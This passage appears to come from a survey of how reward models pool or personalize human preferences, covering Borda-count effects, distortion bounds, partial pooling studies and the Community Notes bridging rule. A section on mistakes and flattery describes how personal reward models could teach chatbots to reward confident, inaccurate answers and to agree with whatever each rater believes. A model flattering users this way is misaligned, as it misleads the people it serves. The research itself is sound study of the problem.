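An answer's Borda count depends on the mix of rivals the builder compares it with. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half the raters value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average value. It also ranks first by Borda count when the third answer makes up 2% of the answers sampled for comparison. At 4%, the first answer overtakes the second, because it beats the third answer 57% of the time, compared with 52% for the second. Collecting more judgments with the same mix of answers wouldn't change this.

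Builders usually sample answers from a language model, which may produce a dozen paraphrases of one answer and a single version of another. Each paraphrase counts as a separate competing answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, though the builder still has to define when two answers are close.

Shirali and colleagues looked for this sensitivity in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys. They divided respondents by political leaning, estimated how much each group valued each option, and calculated how pairwise comparisons between options would have come out. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top choice for 136. In half of the cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling weight between options was enough.

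One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling, the Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was the second or third choice of each political group. "Not at all likely", the most common answer among Republicans, had the highest average value. Moving a fifth of the sampling weight changed the Borda winner.

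Respondents in these surveys each picked one option rather than comparing pairs, and Shirali and colleagues inferred the values from the share of each group that picked each option. They also searched for the smallest change that would reverse some pair, so the 306 rankings could change but would not necessarily do so under ordinary variation in sampling. They report that the Borda count and the average value gave the same ranking in most cases, possibly because the political groups often answered alike. Complete pooling would have done little harm on those questions, at least to groups defined by party.

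### Recovering the average from unanimous verdicts

Pooled data can't in general reveal the average value, but a builder who knows each rater's type can recover it from the cases where all types agree. If the types choose independently, the chance that they all pick a given answer is the product of their separate chances. Multiplying Bradley–Terry odds adds the score gaps, so the odds that a unanimous verdict favors one answer over the other depend on the sum of the types' gaps, which is the average gap times the number of types.

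In the summary example, all three types pick short over medium 6.9% of the time and medium over short 2.5% of the time. Unanimous verdicts therefore favour short by 2.7 to 1, which matches the correct order by average value. But the builder has to discard the other 91% of cases, where the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with four or more types, any training loss of this direct kind that reliably finds the average must ignore every case of disagreement.

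The experiment used pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset, 160,800 for training and 17,104 for testing. Choices by three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and mid-length text, replaced the human labels. A reward model trained on one random type's choice per pair put 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the average value across types. A model trained on unanimous choices reached 93.9%. The same change raised DPO from 67.4% to 71.7%. The reward model improved in all five runs, although results with one random type's choice per pair varied from 85% to 92%.

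This is an optimistic test of accounting for differences. Shirali and colleagues resampled each type's choice until all three agreed, which gave them a usable label for every pair. Real raters would remember their last answer, and a real builder would first have to find out which types exist. The pooled model also did better than one might expect, getting about nine pairs in ten right even though two of the three types wanted opposite things.

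### Distortion: how much average value can pooling lose?

Gölz and colleagues ask how bad the loss can get. They define a training method's distortion as the highest average value any chatbot could have achieved, divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means people could get half what was possible. Values run from 0 to 1, and raters follow a Bradley–Terry model with a consistency parameter β. At β = 5, a rater who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the answer they value more 99.3% of the time.

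Suppose 30% of people value answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0, while the other 70% value X at 0 and Y at 0.2. The average value is 0.30 for X and 0.14 for Y. With β = 5, the first group picks X almost every time and the second picks it 27% of the time, so X wins 48.6% of comparisons. Pooled training therefore favours Y, even though a chatbot that always gave X would provide 2.1 times as much value on average as one that always gave Y.

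Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. When each rater supplies one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. The worst case is worse when raters are more consistent, because their choices show which answer they prefer but little about how strongly they prefer it.

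Standard training can do worse than this minimum. With no limit on how far the chatbot may drift from its earlier behaviour, the distortion from standard training is at least about β when β is large, and at most a multiple of β². With a limit on drift, the distortion can grow exponentially with β, and if the builder doesn't draw the two answers in each pair independently, it may have no upper bound. These are worst cases over every conceivable population, not estimates of what happens with real raters.

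An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum in all these settings. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in an average head-to-head vote, rather than scoring each answer. This also works when majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, a pattern that no ranking by score can represent. Nash learning pools its raters too, so its advantage comes from dropping the single score, not from modelling differences between people. In the example with X and Y, it would also choose Y.

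### Guarantees for each group

A good average can hide a bad result for a particular group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presented a method that extends the minimum distortion to every group on a list at once. The groups may overlap, so one person could count as a nurse, a parent and a Spanish speaker. Each rater still gives only one comparison, but the builder has to record each rater's groups and know the groups of everyone the chatbot later serves.

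The method trains one system that can give different groups different answers. If half of people value only X and the other half value only Y, any single mix of answers has an average value of 0.5, while a system that can tell the two groups apart can reach 1. When nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the limit on drift allows the chatbot to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1, the level at which nothing is lost. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst case is no better than under Nash learning.

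Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained it on one simulated comparison per person and measured the results with ratings they had held back. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. A distortion of 1.28 means that the best fixed mix of coffees for that group would have given it 28% more value than it got. Choosing among four coffees is a much easier problem than handling open-ended conversation. Small groups also remain difficult to serve, because reaching the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of raters requires about ten times as many raters overall as for one that makes up 10%.

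### The case for pooling

Much feedback concerns standards that most people share, such as whether an answer is accurate, follows the instructions or makes sense. Halpern and colleagues, who generally criticize pooling, accept that it has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues find that pooling still ranks answers by average value when raters differ, provided that opinions are equally spread on every answer and a rater's departure from the average on one answer does not predict their departure on another. Pooling goes wrong when some answers divide people more than others, as with the short and long summaries.

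Even where people differ, several answers may be good enough for most of them. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians which of three chatbot answers were acceptable, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers won majority support. They conclude that picking a single winner hides valid alternatives, such as 1957 and 1963 as dates for Malaysia's independence. But participants accepted 65% of all answers, and at that rate about 80% of prompts would have two or more majority-backed answers even if everyone accepted answers at random. The 79% therefore shows that participants accepted answers readily, not that they held different views. If most answers are acceptable to most people, picking a single winner does limited harm, though it may still fail people who find that answer unacceptable.

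Pooling also makes good use of scarce data. In the earlier example of ratings from 0 to 100, four ratings gave a group's average a sampling variance of 100. If the variance of groups' true means, τ², is 25, using the overall mean for every group gives an expected squared error of 25, while using each group's own average gives 100. Partial pooling with the right weight gives 20, only slightly better than complete pooling. A builder with four ratings per group and no good estimate of τ² could reasonably pool completely. These errors are averages over groups, however, and complete pooling gives a larger error for a group far from the mean.

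Majorities often prevail under pooling as well. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and others that standard training respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Without an assumption like this, a Borda count can fail to choose an answer that would beat every other one in a head-to-head vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that an average gives more weight to strong preferences, which could be dangerous if the people with the most extreme preferences then decide the outcome.

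Another argument is that one system often has to serve everyone. The developer may not know who is asking, and Shirali and colleagues add that a common standard of truth or safety sometimes matters more than individual taste. Like cost, these are reasons to deploy one chatbot, but not to model its users as identical.

### Majority labels and written principles

Many prominent deployments go further than pooling. According to Halpern and colleagues, they reduce each pair's judgments to the majority's choice before fitting the scores, and treat the disagreement as noise. This changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. If enough raters judged each pair in the summary example, medium would win both of its contests, and the reward model would learn from labels that always favour it, so a preference of 50.3% would look like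 100%. The survey relies on published work, and companies may combine raters' judgments differently in their current models.

Some developers replace many of the human judgments with an AI system's. In Constitutional AI, a language model compares answers using a written set of principles, called a constitution. Halpern and colleagues argue that this moves the pooling of views from judgments about answers to the choice of principles. The constitution's writers have to combine different views about which principles to include, and someone or something must still decide what to do when two principles conflict.

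A constitution might tell the AI judge to respect people's independence and also to prevent serious harm. In the question about the 81-year-old driver, one answer does better on the first principle and the other on the second, so the judge has to balance them, and the reward model then learns that balance for everyone. Outsiders can read and dispute written principles, whereas few people would notice that a Bradley–Terry fit had applied a Borda count. But unless the constitution specifies how to rank the two principles, outsiders can't tell from its text how the judge balances them.

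AI judgments also contain less evidence about disagreement than human labels do. A builder who has kept individual human labels can look for groups that consistently differ. An AI judge, however, may favour the same answer every time, even on a question that splits the public in half. Asking it again would measure how stable its judgment is, so the builder would still need answers from people to find out how much they differ.

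## Presuming difference: reward models fitted to each person

To model people as different, a builder has to record who made each judgment, which the standard training record leaves out. The simplest next step is to fit a separate model for each person. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) does this for chatbot rankings by computing Bradley–Terry scores, and Elo ratings like those used in chess, from each person's votes separately. This is no pooling, so Ana's three picks would again imply an infinite preference for long answers. Most published methods avoid such results by sharing part of the model across people.

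### Clusters and personal weights

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes sorting raters into clusters and fitting one reward model per cluster when individuals supply too little data to fit their own. Using fewer, larger clusters reduces noise but averages over more of the real differences between raters. With a single cluster, the method becomes the standard pooled model.

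A more common design describes every answer by the same set of features and lets people weight those features differently:

score for person u = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + …

The features f might capture an answer's length or warmth, though in practice they are learned in training and have no labels. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) recommends far more shared parameters than personal ones, so that the model adapts quickly to a new person. *LoRe* (2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) use the same structure. For a new person, the builder keeps the features and estimates only that person's weights. Park and colleagues' guarantees for this design require raters whose weights differ in enough directions. If no rater cares about warmth, for example, the model can't learn to measure warmth from their choices.

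How much this design pools depends on how the builder estimates the weights. Suppose the only feature is length, coded 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones. The crowd's weight is −0.85, which reproduces its 30% chance of picking a long answer. If the builder fits Ana's weight freely, it is infinite. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, instead write each person's weights as the population's weights plus a personal departure, and penalise large departures. Such a penalty is equivalent to assuming a value of τ². If that value gives people's weights a standard deviation of 1, Ana's estimated chance of picking the long answer next time is 59%. If the standard deviation is 0.5, her estimated chance is 40%.

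| Method | What people share | Pooling |
|---|---|---|
| One model per person | No judgments | None |
| Clusters | All scores within a cluster | Complete within clusters, none between them |
| Shared features, free personal weights | The features | Complete for features, none for weights |
| Shared features, penalised departures | The features and the average weights | Complete for features, partial for weights |

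The estimates can also move towards something other than the average person. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) starts each person with equal expected weights on all features, then updates the weights using that person's comparisons. The estimate for someone who has made few comparisons therefore stays close to equal weights, even if most people care mainly about one feature.

Limits on the weights can rule out some differences between people. LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so with one feature everybody has the same tastes. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on simulated people who often wanted opposite things. With one feature, LoRe predicted 51% of choices, about the same as chance, while their method, which allows negative weights, predicted 89%. LoRe needed a second feature to match that accuracy.

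### The PEBS study

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested partial pooling on 1,394 raters from PRISM, whose participants come from 75 countries and score chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Raj first trained a single reward model on the participants' pooled preferences, then looked for the best way to convert its score for an answer into the rating that a particular person would give:

rating = slope × model score + offset

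The offset measures how lenient a rater is, and the slope measures how strongly their ratings respond to the model's score. Raj fitted this line to each rater separately and estimated how much the true slopes and offsets vary between raters. The method then moves each rater's slope and offset towards the population's, using the usual partial-pooling weight. Raj hid a fifth of the ratings at a time and predicted them from the rest.

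| Conversion from score to rating | Typical error, in points | Change from the shared line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everybody | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| Partially pooled lines | 23.33 | −8.6% |

Most of the improvement came from allowing raters to differ at all. Fitting a separate line to each rater removed 1.79 points of error, and partial pooling removed another 0.40. But these raters gave between 6 and 144 ratings each, and pooling matters more when records are shorter. When Raj reduced the number of ratings, separate lines needed 20 per person to match the shared line, while partial pooling beat it with five or more.

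The study's variance estimates help explain these thresholds. Raters' offsets have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and single ratings scatter around the population's line by about 23.5. A rater's own offset therefore gets about half the weight after five ratings and 80% after 20.

For people with about three ratings, partial pooling did worse than the shared line. With correct weights this wouldn't happen on average, so the estimated weights, or the assumptions behind them, must be wrong for records this short. Raj advises builders to use the shared line until a person has given five ratings.

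Compared with the shared line, partial pooling reduced the error for 71.9% of raters and increased it for 28.1%. Raj connects the losses with rare raters who really are extreme, and recommends checking how the method treats minorities. Partial pooling does predict extreme raters less accurately than a long record of their own would, but it usually improves on the shared line, which ignores their difference entirely. The 28.1% are more likely to be ordinary raters with misleading records. Suppose a rater is truly 2 points more lenient than average, but their five ratings happen to come out 15 points high. Partial pooling adds nearly 8 points and misses by almost 6, while the shared line would have missed by 2.

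The 8.6% gain shrank under stricter tests. It was 7.6% when Raj predicted each rater's later ratings from earlier ones, and 5.9% when the method predicted ratings for a whole conversation it hadn't seen. On that second test, *P-GenRM* (2026), which groups people around learned prototypes, gained 8.1%. On PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, Raj's method gained 9.7%.

### Leniency is not preference

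Most of the PRISM gain came from adjusting for how leniently each person rates. Adjusting only these offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, while adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. The offsets helped even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores, which removed all information about which answers were good. A builder can get most of the benefit by learning that one person tends to give 80s and another 60s, without learning what either likes.

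The method also leaves the order of the answers unchanged for all but one of the 1,394 raters, whose line had a slightly negative slope. A line with a positive slope never reverses two scores. Both the shared and the partially pooled lines put 68.34% of pairs in the right order. If Ana prefers long answers and the reward model scores short ones higher, correcting for her leniency won't help her get a long one.

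Leniency also cancels out when a rater compares two answers, because it raises both scores equally. Correcting for it therefore helps little in pipelines that collect comparisons. On MultiPref, where raters compare answers on a five-point scale, Raj's method reduced the error by only 0.47%.

Raj replies that training depends on the size of score gaps as well as their order. Training two chatbots on preference pairs relabelled with the corrected scores raised their accuracy by 9 and 13 percentage points on people outside the training data. So correcting for how people use a scale may be worthwhile, but it is a different task from finding out whether they want different things.

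### When personal models lose to a shared one

Eldagla and colleagues tested directly for differences in preference. They fitted their model to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a study of 15,000 people in five countries, then measured how much accuracy fell when they set each person's departures from the population's weights to zero. On Community Alignment, they used 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each. The population's weights alone predicted about 67% of held-back choices, compared with 64% for a general-purpose reward model. Adding the personal departures changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. Neither removing the penalty on departures nor restricting the test to people with at least 200 comparisons helped. For newcomers with five comparisons each, personal weights reduced accuracy by 1.2 points. On PRISM, personal weights gave no reliable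 benefit either.

This is compatible with Raj's result on PRISM, because people can differ a lot in how they use a scale but much less in which of two answers they pick.

Finding no differences could mean that the method can't detect them, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on data with planted differences. Among simulated people with opposing tastes, weights fitted to each person predicted 91% of choices, while a single shared set predicted 52%. They also altered the PRISM data so that two groups had opposite preferences, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The planted preference was strong, at half the size of the typical difference between two answers, so the method could have missed weaker differences. The method also relies on one reward model's representation of the answers, so it can't detect a preference for something that this representation leaves out.

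The same paper corrects an earlier result. LoRe's published code had added brackets and quotation marks to rejected answers but not to chosen ones, so a model could identify the rejected answer by its punctuation. After Eldagla and colleagues fixed this, LoRe's accuracy on held-back choices fell from about 98% to 59%, roughly the level of the general-purpose model. On Community Alignment, it correctly predicted 99.5% of the choices it was trained on but only 61% of new ones.

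In other comparisons, the result depends on the task. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, had a chatbot write up to 30 drafts in a person's style and a reward model choose one. They scored the choice by how many words it shared with what the person had written. On product reviews, personal reward models chose worse drafts than a shared one, although on average their scores tracked quality slightly better (a correlation of 0.43, against 0.40). That average covers only 20 people, and for five of them the personal model gave every draft nearly the same score, which never happened with the shared model. On titles for scholarly papers, the shared model did no better than picking at random, and personal models tracked quality better (0.37 against 0.24).

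*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models pick answers that meet a particular person's stated criteria over answers that ignore them. The best general model picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time without any information about the person, while reward models built for personalization scored between 49% and 68%. However, the general models were trained differently, and the benchmark has only one question per person, so the personalized methods had little to learn from. A shared Bradley–Terry model with the same base and training data as the personalized ones scored 58% to 61%, and two of the four personalized methods clearly beat it in two of the three subject areas.

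General models did this well partly because people's personal criteria overlap with what most people want. Human checkers also rated the rejected answers lower for accuracy and helpfulness, so some of the differences that seemed personal were differences in quality.

### How newer methods respond

Zhang and He's solution is a personal model that predicts its own uncertainty as well as a score. Examples it can't predict count for less during training. The model still pools nothing between people, but it was the only method whose choices kept improving on all five writing tasks as the number of drafts grew.

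*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar discount with shared information. Its model represents each person as a bell-shaped range of possible preferences, which narrows as the person makes more judgments. It compares that range with a set of preference styles learned from everybody. On PersonalLLM, a benchmark of simulated people, an ordinary shared model predicted 90.4% of choices when tastes were most diverse. Four earlier personal methods did worse, at 87% to 89%, even though the benchmark is designed to include differences between people. One of them scored 94% for people it had trained on and 81% for new people. Lee and colleagues' method reached 95.3% overall.

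On PRISM, their method scored 61.8% and the shared model 60.1%. When they removed the discount for uncertain estimates of how people differ, their method fell to 58.2%, so its small advantage on real people depended on that discount. This comparison also can't show how much of the gain came from the personal weights, since the two models differ in other ways. Eldagla and colleagues' test isolates the effect of personalization better because it switches off only the personal part of one fitted model.

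Another response is to replace personal parameters with a shared model that takes the person's history as input. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) trained a small ranking model on the chatbot's internal representation of the question, the person's history and each draft. It matched methods that fit personal parameters to labelled comparisons, but needed no such labels. In *Personalized RewardBench*, however, adding people's earlier questions to a general reward model's input lowered its accuracy. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when another model first turned the history into a list of criteria.

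Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, studied a shared model that infers a new person's preferences from examples of their choices. They proved that if the examples record only which answer the person chose, a simple one-layer version can stay wrong about some people however many examples it is given. In their analysis, adding the time each person took to choose removes this bias, because quick choices tend to indicate strong preferences.

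### Guessing from group membership

Raj tested whether six characteristics (age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English) could replace personal calibration, which would be useful when a person's record is short. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and leniency remained, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. Guessing people's leniency from their gender would reduce the typical error by less than 1% compared with assuming that everyone has average leniency.

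This is good evidence against using demographics to predict how people use a rating scale, but only indirect evidence about values. Nurses and laypeople could be equally lenient and still want different medical answers. Ivey and colleagues' work on offensive language is closer to the question of values, and there too people seemed to disagree for reasons other than demographics.

Those who favour using group information can reply that a group's average can serve as a starting point without overriding the individual, as in the Fay–Herriot model. If group membership predicts little, a well-fitted model will also give it little weight. The danger of a wrong guess is greatest for newcomers, who have not yet supplied any judgments that could correct it.

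### Mistakes and flattery

More data from a person reduces noise and the need to guess their preferences from groups, but it can entrench a mistake. Suppose Ana prefers confident answers because she wrongly believes they are more accurate. A shared model would treat her picks as noise if other raters noticed the errors. A personal model would learn to reward confident, inaccurate answers, and partial pooling would protect her less as she gave more feedback.

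One way to limit this risk is to avoid attributing patterns of judgment to individual raters. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses crowdsourced judgments of simulated robots' movements, in which raters contradict both each other and themselves. Its reward model combines four specialised scorers in proportions that depend on the movement, not on the rater. It can therefore apply different criteria to different movements without treating a rater's errors as that rater's values. On average, robots trained with it did better than those trained with the single models tested. But it gives a movement the same score for every rater, even when raters want different things from that movement.

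Personal models may also learn to tell people what they want to hear. Suppose raters are split evenly between two opposing views on a question, and each picks the answer that matches their own view 80% of the time. In pooled data the two groups' preferences cancel out, but a personal model would score the answer that matches its rater's view about 1.4 higher, and a chatbot trained on that model would learn to agree with the rater.

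The studies above can't show how often this happens. They mostly evaluate a personal model by how well it predicts a person's choices, ratings or writing, and a model that had learned to flatter could predict all of these well. Shared models also reward flattery if most raters like it. Pooling cancels only flattery that pleases some raters and annoys others.

The builder can address both problems by restricting what the personal part of the model can change. Length, format and tone could have personal weights, while a shared model scores accuracy. Ana would then get long answers without getting false ones. This requires separate judgments of accuracy and preference, and somebody has to decide which features are personal and which are shared. A blunt correction of a person's mistake, for example, involves both accuracy and tone.

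## Requiring agreement to be shown: the Community Notes rule

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), estimates how people differ in order to find what they approve of in common, whereas a personal reward model estimates what Ana wants so that a chatbot can give it to her. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers, called raters, mark each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. Researchers call a rule that rewards approval across opposed groups "bridging". In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the designers recalls wanting notes on polarizing topics such as COVID to appeal even to "people who normally disagree". Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and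 Threads, which infers whether people hold different views partly from how they rate notes.

The system presumes that a note's supporters may simply share its politics until the ratings show otherwise. But it still produces one verdict for everyone, so all readers see the same note under a post, or none. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the original design in *Birdwatch*, which was then Twitter's name for the system, and point out that the same mathematics is usually used to personalize recommendations. A recommender would use raters' viewpoints to show each person the notes they like, while Community Notes estimates those viewpoints to subtract their effect on the ratings.

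### The four terms

The model codes "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It predicts the rating that rater u gives note n as:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the overall mean, or how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater's leniency.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness once the other terms have explained what they can. This score decides whether X publishes the note.
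- f_u × f_n is the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's. The product is positive if they are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.

Nobody tells the model who is on the left or the right. It infers viewpoints from the ratings alone, placing raters who judge the same notes alike close together on a line. To fit the model, a computer looks for the values that minimise:

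Σ (rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + Σ i_u² + Σ i_n²) + 0.03 × (Σ f_u² + Σ f_n²)

The last two parts penalise large values. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that these penalties act as priors centred on zero, so the model partially pools its estimates and assumes five times as much variance in notes' viewpoints as in their helpfulness.

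The ratio of five to one matters most when all of a note's raters come from the same side. Suppose the overall mean and the raters' leniency add up to 0.30, and ten raters with a viewpoint of 1 all call a note helpful. The remaining 0.70 could mean that the note is helpful to everyone or that it shares its raters' viewpoint, and the ratings fit both explanations equally well. The penalties assign five-sixths of the 0.70 to viewpoint, which leaves a helpfulness score of 0.12, and another thousand approvals from the same side would not change that score. If the two penalties were equal, the score would be 0.35.

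In the 2022 design, Twitter published notes that scored at least 0.40. It labelled notes at −0.08 or below "not helpful", and those in between "needs more ratings". Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty on helpfulness because they considered publishing a bad note worse than withholding a good one, given the risks to the community and to Twitter's reputation. A high threshold also makes bad notes less likely to be published, but withholds more good ones.

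However, the model treats newcomers as politically neutral until they have rated enough notes, as Goyal and colleagues observe, because the penalty on viewpoints pulls raters with short records towards zero. If ten raters with a viewpoint of zero approve a note, viewpoint can't explain any of their approval, and the note scores 0.69. Approval from partisans who have rated few notes can therefore be mistaken for evidence of agreement. The 2022 design excluded raters with fewer than ten ratings, which reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

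### Two notes with the same average rating

Suppose a post claims that crime in a city doubled last year. One note gives the police figure, a rise of 4%, and accuses the poster's party of lying. Another gives only the figure. Ten raters judge both notes. Eight have a viewpoint of 1, two have a viewpoint of −1, and the overall mean and leniency again add up to 0.30. Goyal and colleagues give an exact formula for a note's score when the values for its raters are already known, and it produces these results:

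| | Note with the accusation | Note with only the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals from the larger camp | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Approvals from the smaller camp | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Average rating | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.50 | −0.12 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Result at a threshold of 0.40 | Withheld | Published |

Each score is close to the average of the two camps' approval rates, minus the 0.30. For the first note that is (1 + 0)/2 − 0.30 = 0.20, and for the second (0.75 + 1)/2 − 0.30 = 0.575, which the penalties reduce slightly. The camp of two therefore counts as much as the camp of eight. A simple vote can't distinguish the notes. Twitter's earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", would have withheld both.

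This also gives each member of the smaller camp about four times the influence of a member of the larger one. If one of the two people in the smaller camp changed their mind about the second note, its score would fall to 0.32 and X would withhold it, whereas if one of the eight in the larger camp did, the score would fall only to 0.50. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, cite simulations by Truong and others in which small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appeared.

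When the camps are the same size, the score depends only on the average rating, so a note with 100% approval in one camp and 60% in the other scores the same as a note with 80% in both. X's current system has further checks, including a requirement that a note's viewpoint lie between −0.5 and 0.5, but the uneven note would pass that one.

### The 2022 survey experiment

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes on Twitter users outside the programme. Some saw only a potentially misleading post, while others also saw a note. Both groups said whether they agreed with the post's main claim. In December 2021, notes chosen by the new model made people 41% less likely to agree, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule and 22% for all the notes in the survey.

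The designers had used that survey to choose among several algorithms, so luck may have inflated the chosen algorithm's result. A new survey in April 2022 found a 26% reduction. The notes in the April survey could qualify with a lower score than publication required, which may also explain the smaller effect. The notes clearly informed people, but it is uncertain how much the algorithm improved on simple voting.

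The effect on agreement did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, but their opinions of the notes themselves differed more. In April, 64% of users found the selected notes helpful, including nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans, so notes can be approved across camps without being equally popular in each. In the December survey, the new model had raised perceived helpfulness over the simpler methods by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans, who made up about a fifth of respondents.

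Twitter also ran a live experiment, in which people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. The experiment compared notes with no notes, so it can't show whether bridging chooses better notes than a vote would.

### A second axis of disagreement

Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters, using public data from June 2026. X had published 10.85% of the notes. It had published 27% of those about scams and fraud, but only 6% to 7% of those about immigration or about Israel and Gaza.

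Andreou and Sirivianos then gave every rater and note a second viewpoint. On ratings they had held back from a later, smaller release of the data, the typical error fell by 6%, from 0.309 to 0.290. A third viewpoint lowered it only to 0.289. The second viewpoint captured more than which topics people rated, because when they estimated raters' positions without any notes on COVID or Ukraine, those positions still helped to predict ratings on both topics.

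They interpreted the first axis as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. They did not measure anyone's trust, and the second axis may partly reflect region or language. Wojcik and colleagues had also tried a second viewpoint axis in 2022, but decided it added too little for their small dataset. They expected to add more axes as the data grew, but every model in the current system still uses only one.

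To see what this omits, Andreou and Sirivianos took notes with at least 100 ratings, selected the fifth that divided raters least on the first axis, and grouped those by how strongly they divided raters on the second. X had published 71.5% of the notes in the group least divisive on the second axis and 11.7% in the most divisive group. The 100-rating minimum matters because notes that divide people on the second axis also attract fewer ratings, which by itself makes publication less likely.

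Andreou and Sirivianos caution that the missing axis doesn't explain the fall. The notes that X rarely published have low helpfulness scores whether the model uses one axis or two, so adding the second would not get them published under the current rule. Some may simply be less helpful. But the one-axis model loses the information that people at one end of the second axis support these notes.

Suppose half the raters in each political camp trust health agencies and half don't, and only those who trust them approve of a note, all of them doing so. With the same 0.30 as before, the note's score is about 0.20. A badly worded note that half of every group likes gets the same score. A two-axis model would also give both notes 0.20, but it would record that the first divides people by trust and the second doesn't. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should publish notes like the first.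 Requiring agreement on both axes would be stricter than the present rule, while accepting agreement on either would be more permissive.

A system can therefore presume difference on one dimension while using complete pooling, which presumes agreement, on all others. Community Notes has a term for political disagreement, so it can discount approval that comes from only one political camp. It has no term for disagreement about institutions, so that disagreement mostly ends up as a lower helpfulness score or as noise.

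Goyal and colleagues defend using a single axis. They note that one axis explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress, and warn that extra axes may fit noise because most raters judge very few notes. Their own results are less favourable to a single axis. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, the ordinary model's squared error on held-back ratings was 0.082 with one axis and 0.071 with two. That is a 7% reduction in typical error, close to the 6% that Andreou and Sirivianos found. Goyal and colleagues reply that the system is not meant to predict ratings. That is true, but if the second axis is only noise, it is hard to explain why it improves predictions on held-back data.

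Requiring evidence of agreement also affects communities with few raters. X published 7.8% of notes in Greek script, which had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. After Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%, slightly above the overall rate. The rule treated Greek notes no more harshly than others, but it leaves notes unpublished by default, and too few people had rated the Greek ones to show agreement.

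### Does the rule push minority raters towards the majority?

The 2022 design fits the model twice. The first fit gives each note a provisional verdict. Before the second fit, the system removes raters whose early ratings matched fewer than 66% of these verdicts. Together with a similar filter for people who write notes, this removed about half of all raters and ratings. Like Dawid–Skene, the system evaluates raters by their agreement with a result inferred from other raters, but here that result already requires support across camps. Since September 2022, agreement with the final verdicts has also affected whether a rater may write notes.

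Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, argue that this rewards people for guessing the verdict instead of giving their own opinion. They reconstructed raters' viewpoints before and after the change. The minority shrank from 41.6% to 36.2% of raters, and its remaining members were closer to the centre on average, though with wide margins of error. Raters who had been active before the change moved towards the majority more than those who joined afterwards. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

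In a theoretical model by Alimohammadi and colleagues, a rating is a weighted average of the rater's own opinion and the verdict the rater expects from the system. A rater who considers a note unhelpful (0), expects the system to find it helpful (1), and gives the expected verdict a weight of 40% would report 0.4. They prove that when raters behave this way, the estimated helpfulness of at least one note stays wrong however many ratings arrive. Pressure to conform would then produce some of the agreement that the system uses as evidence.

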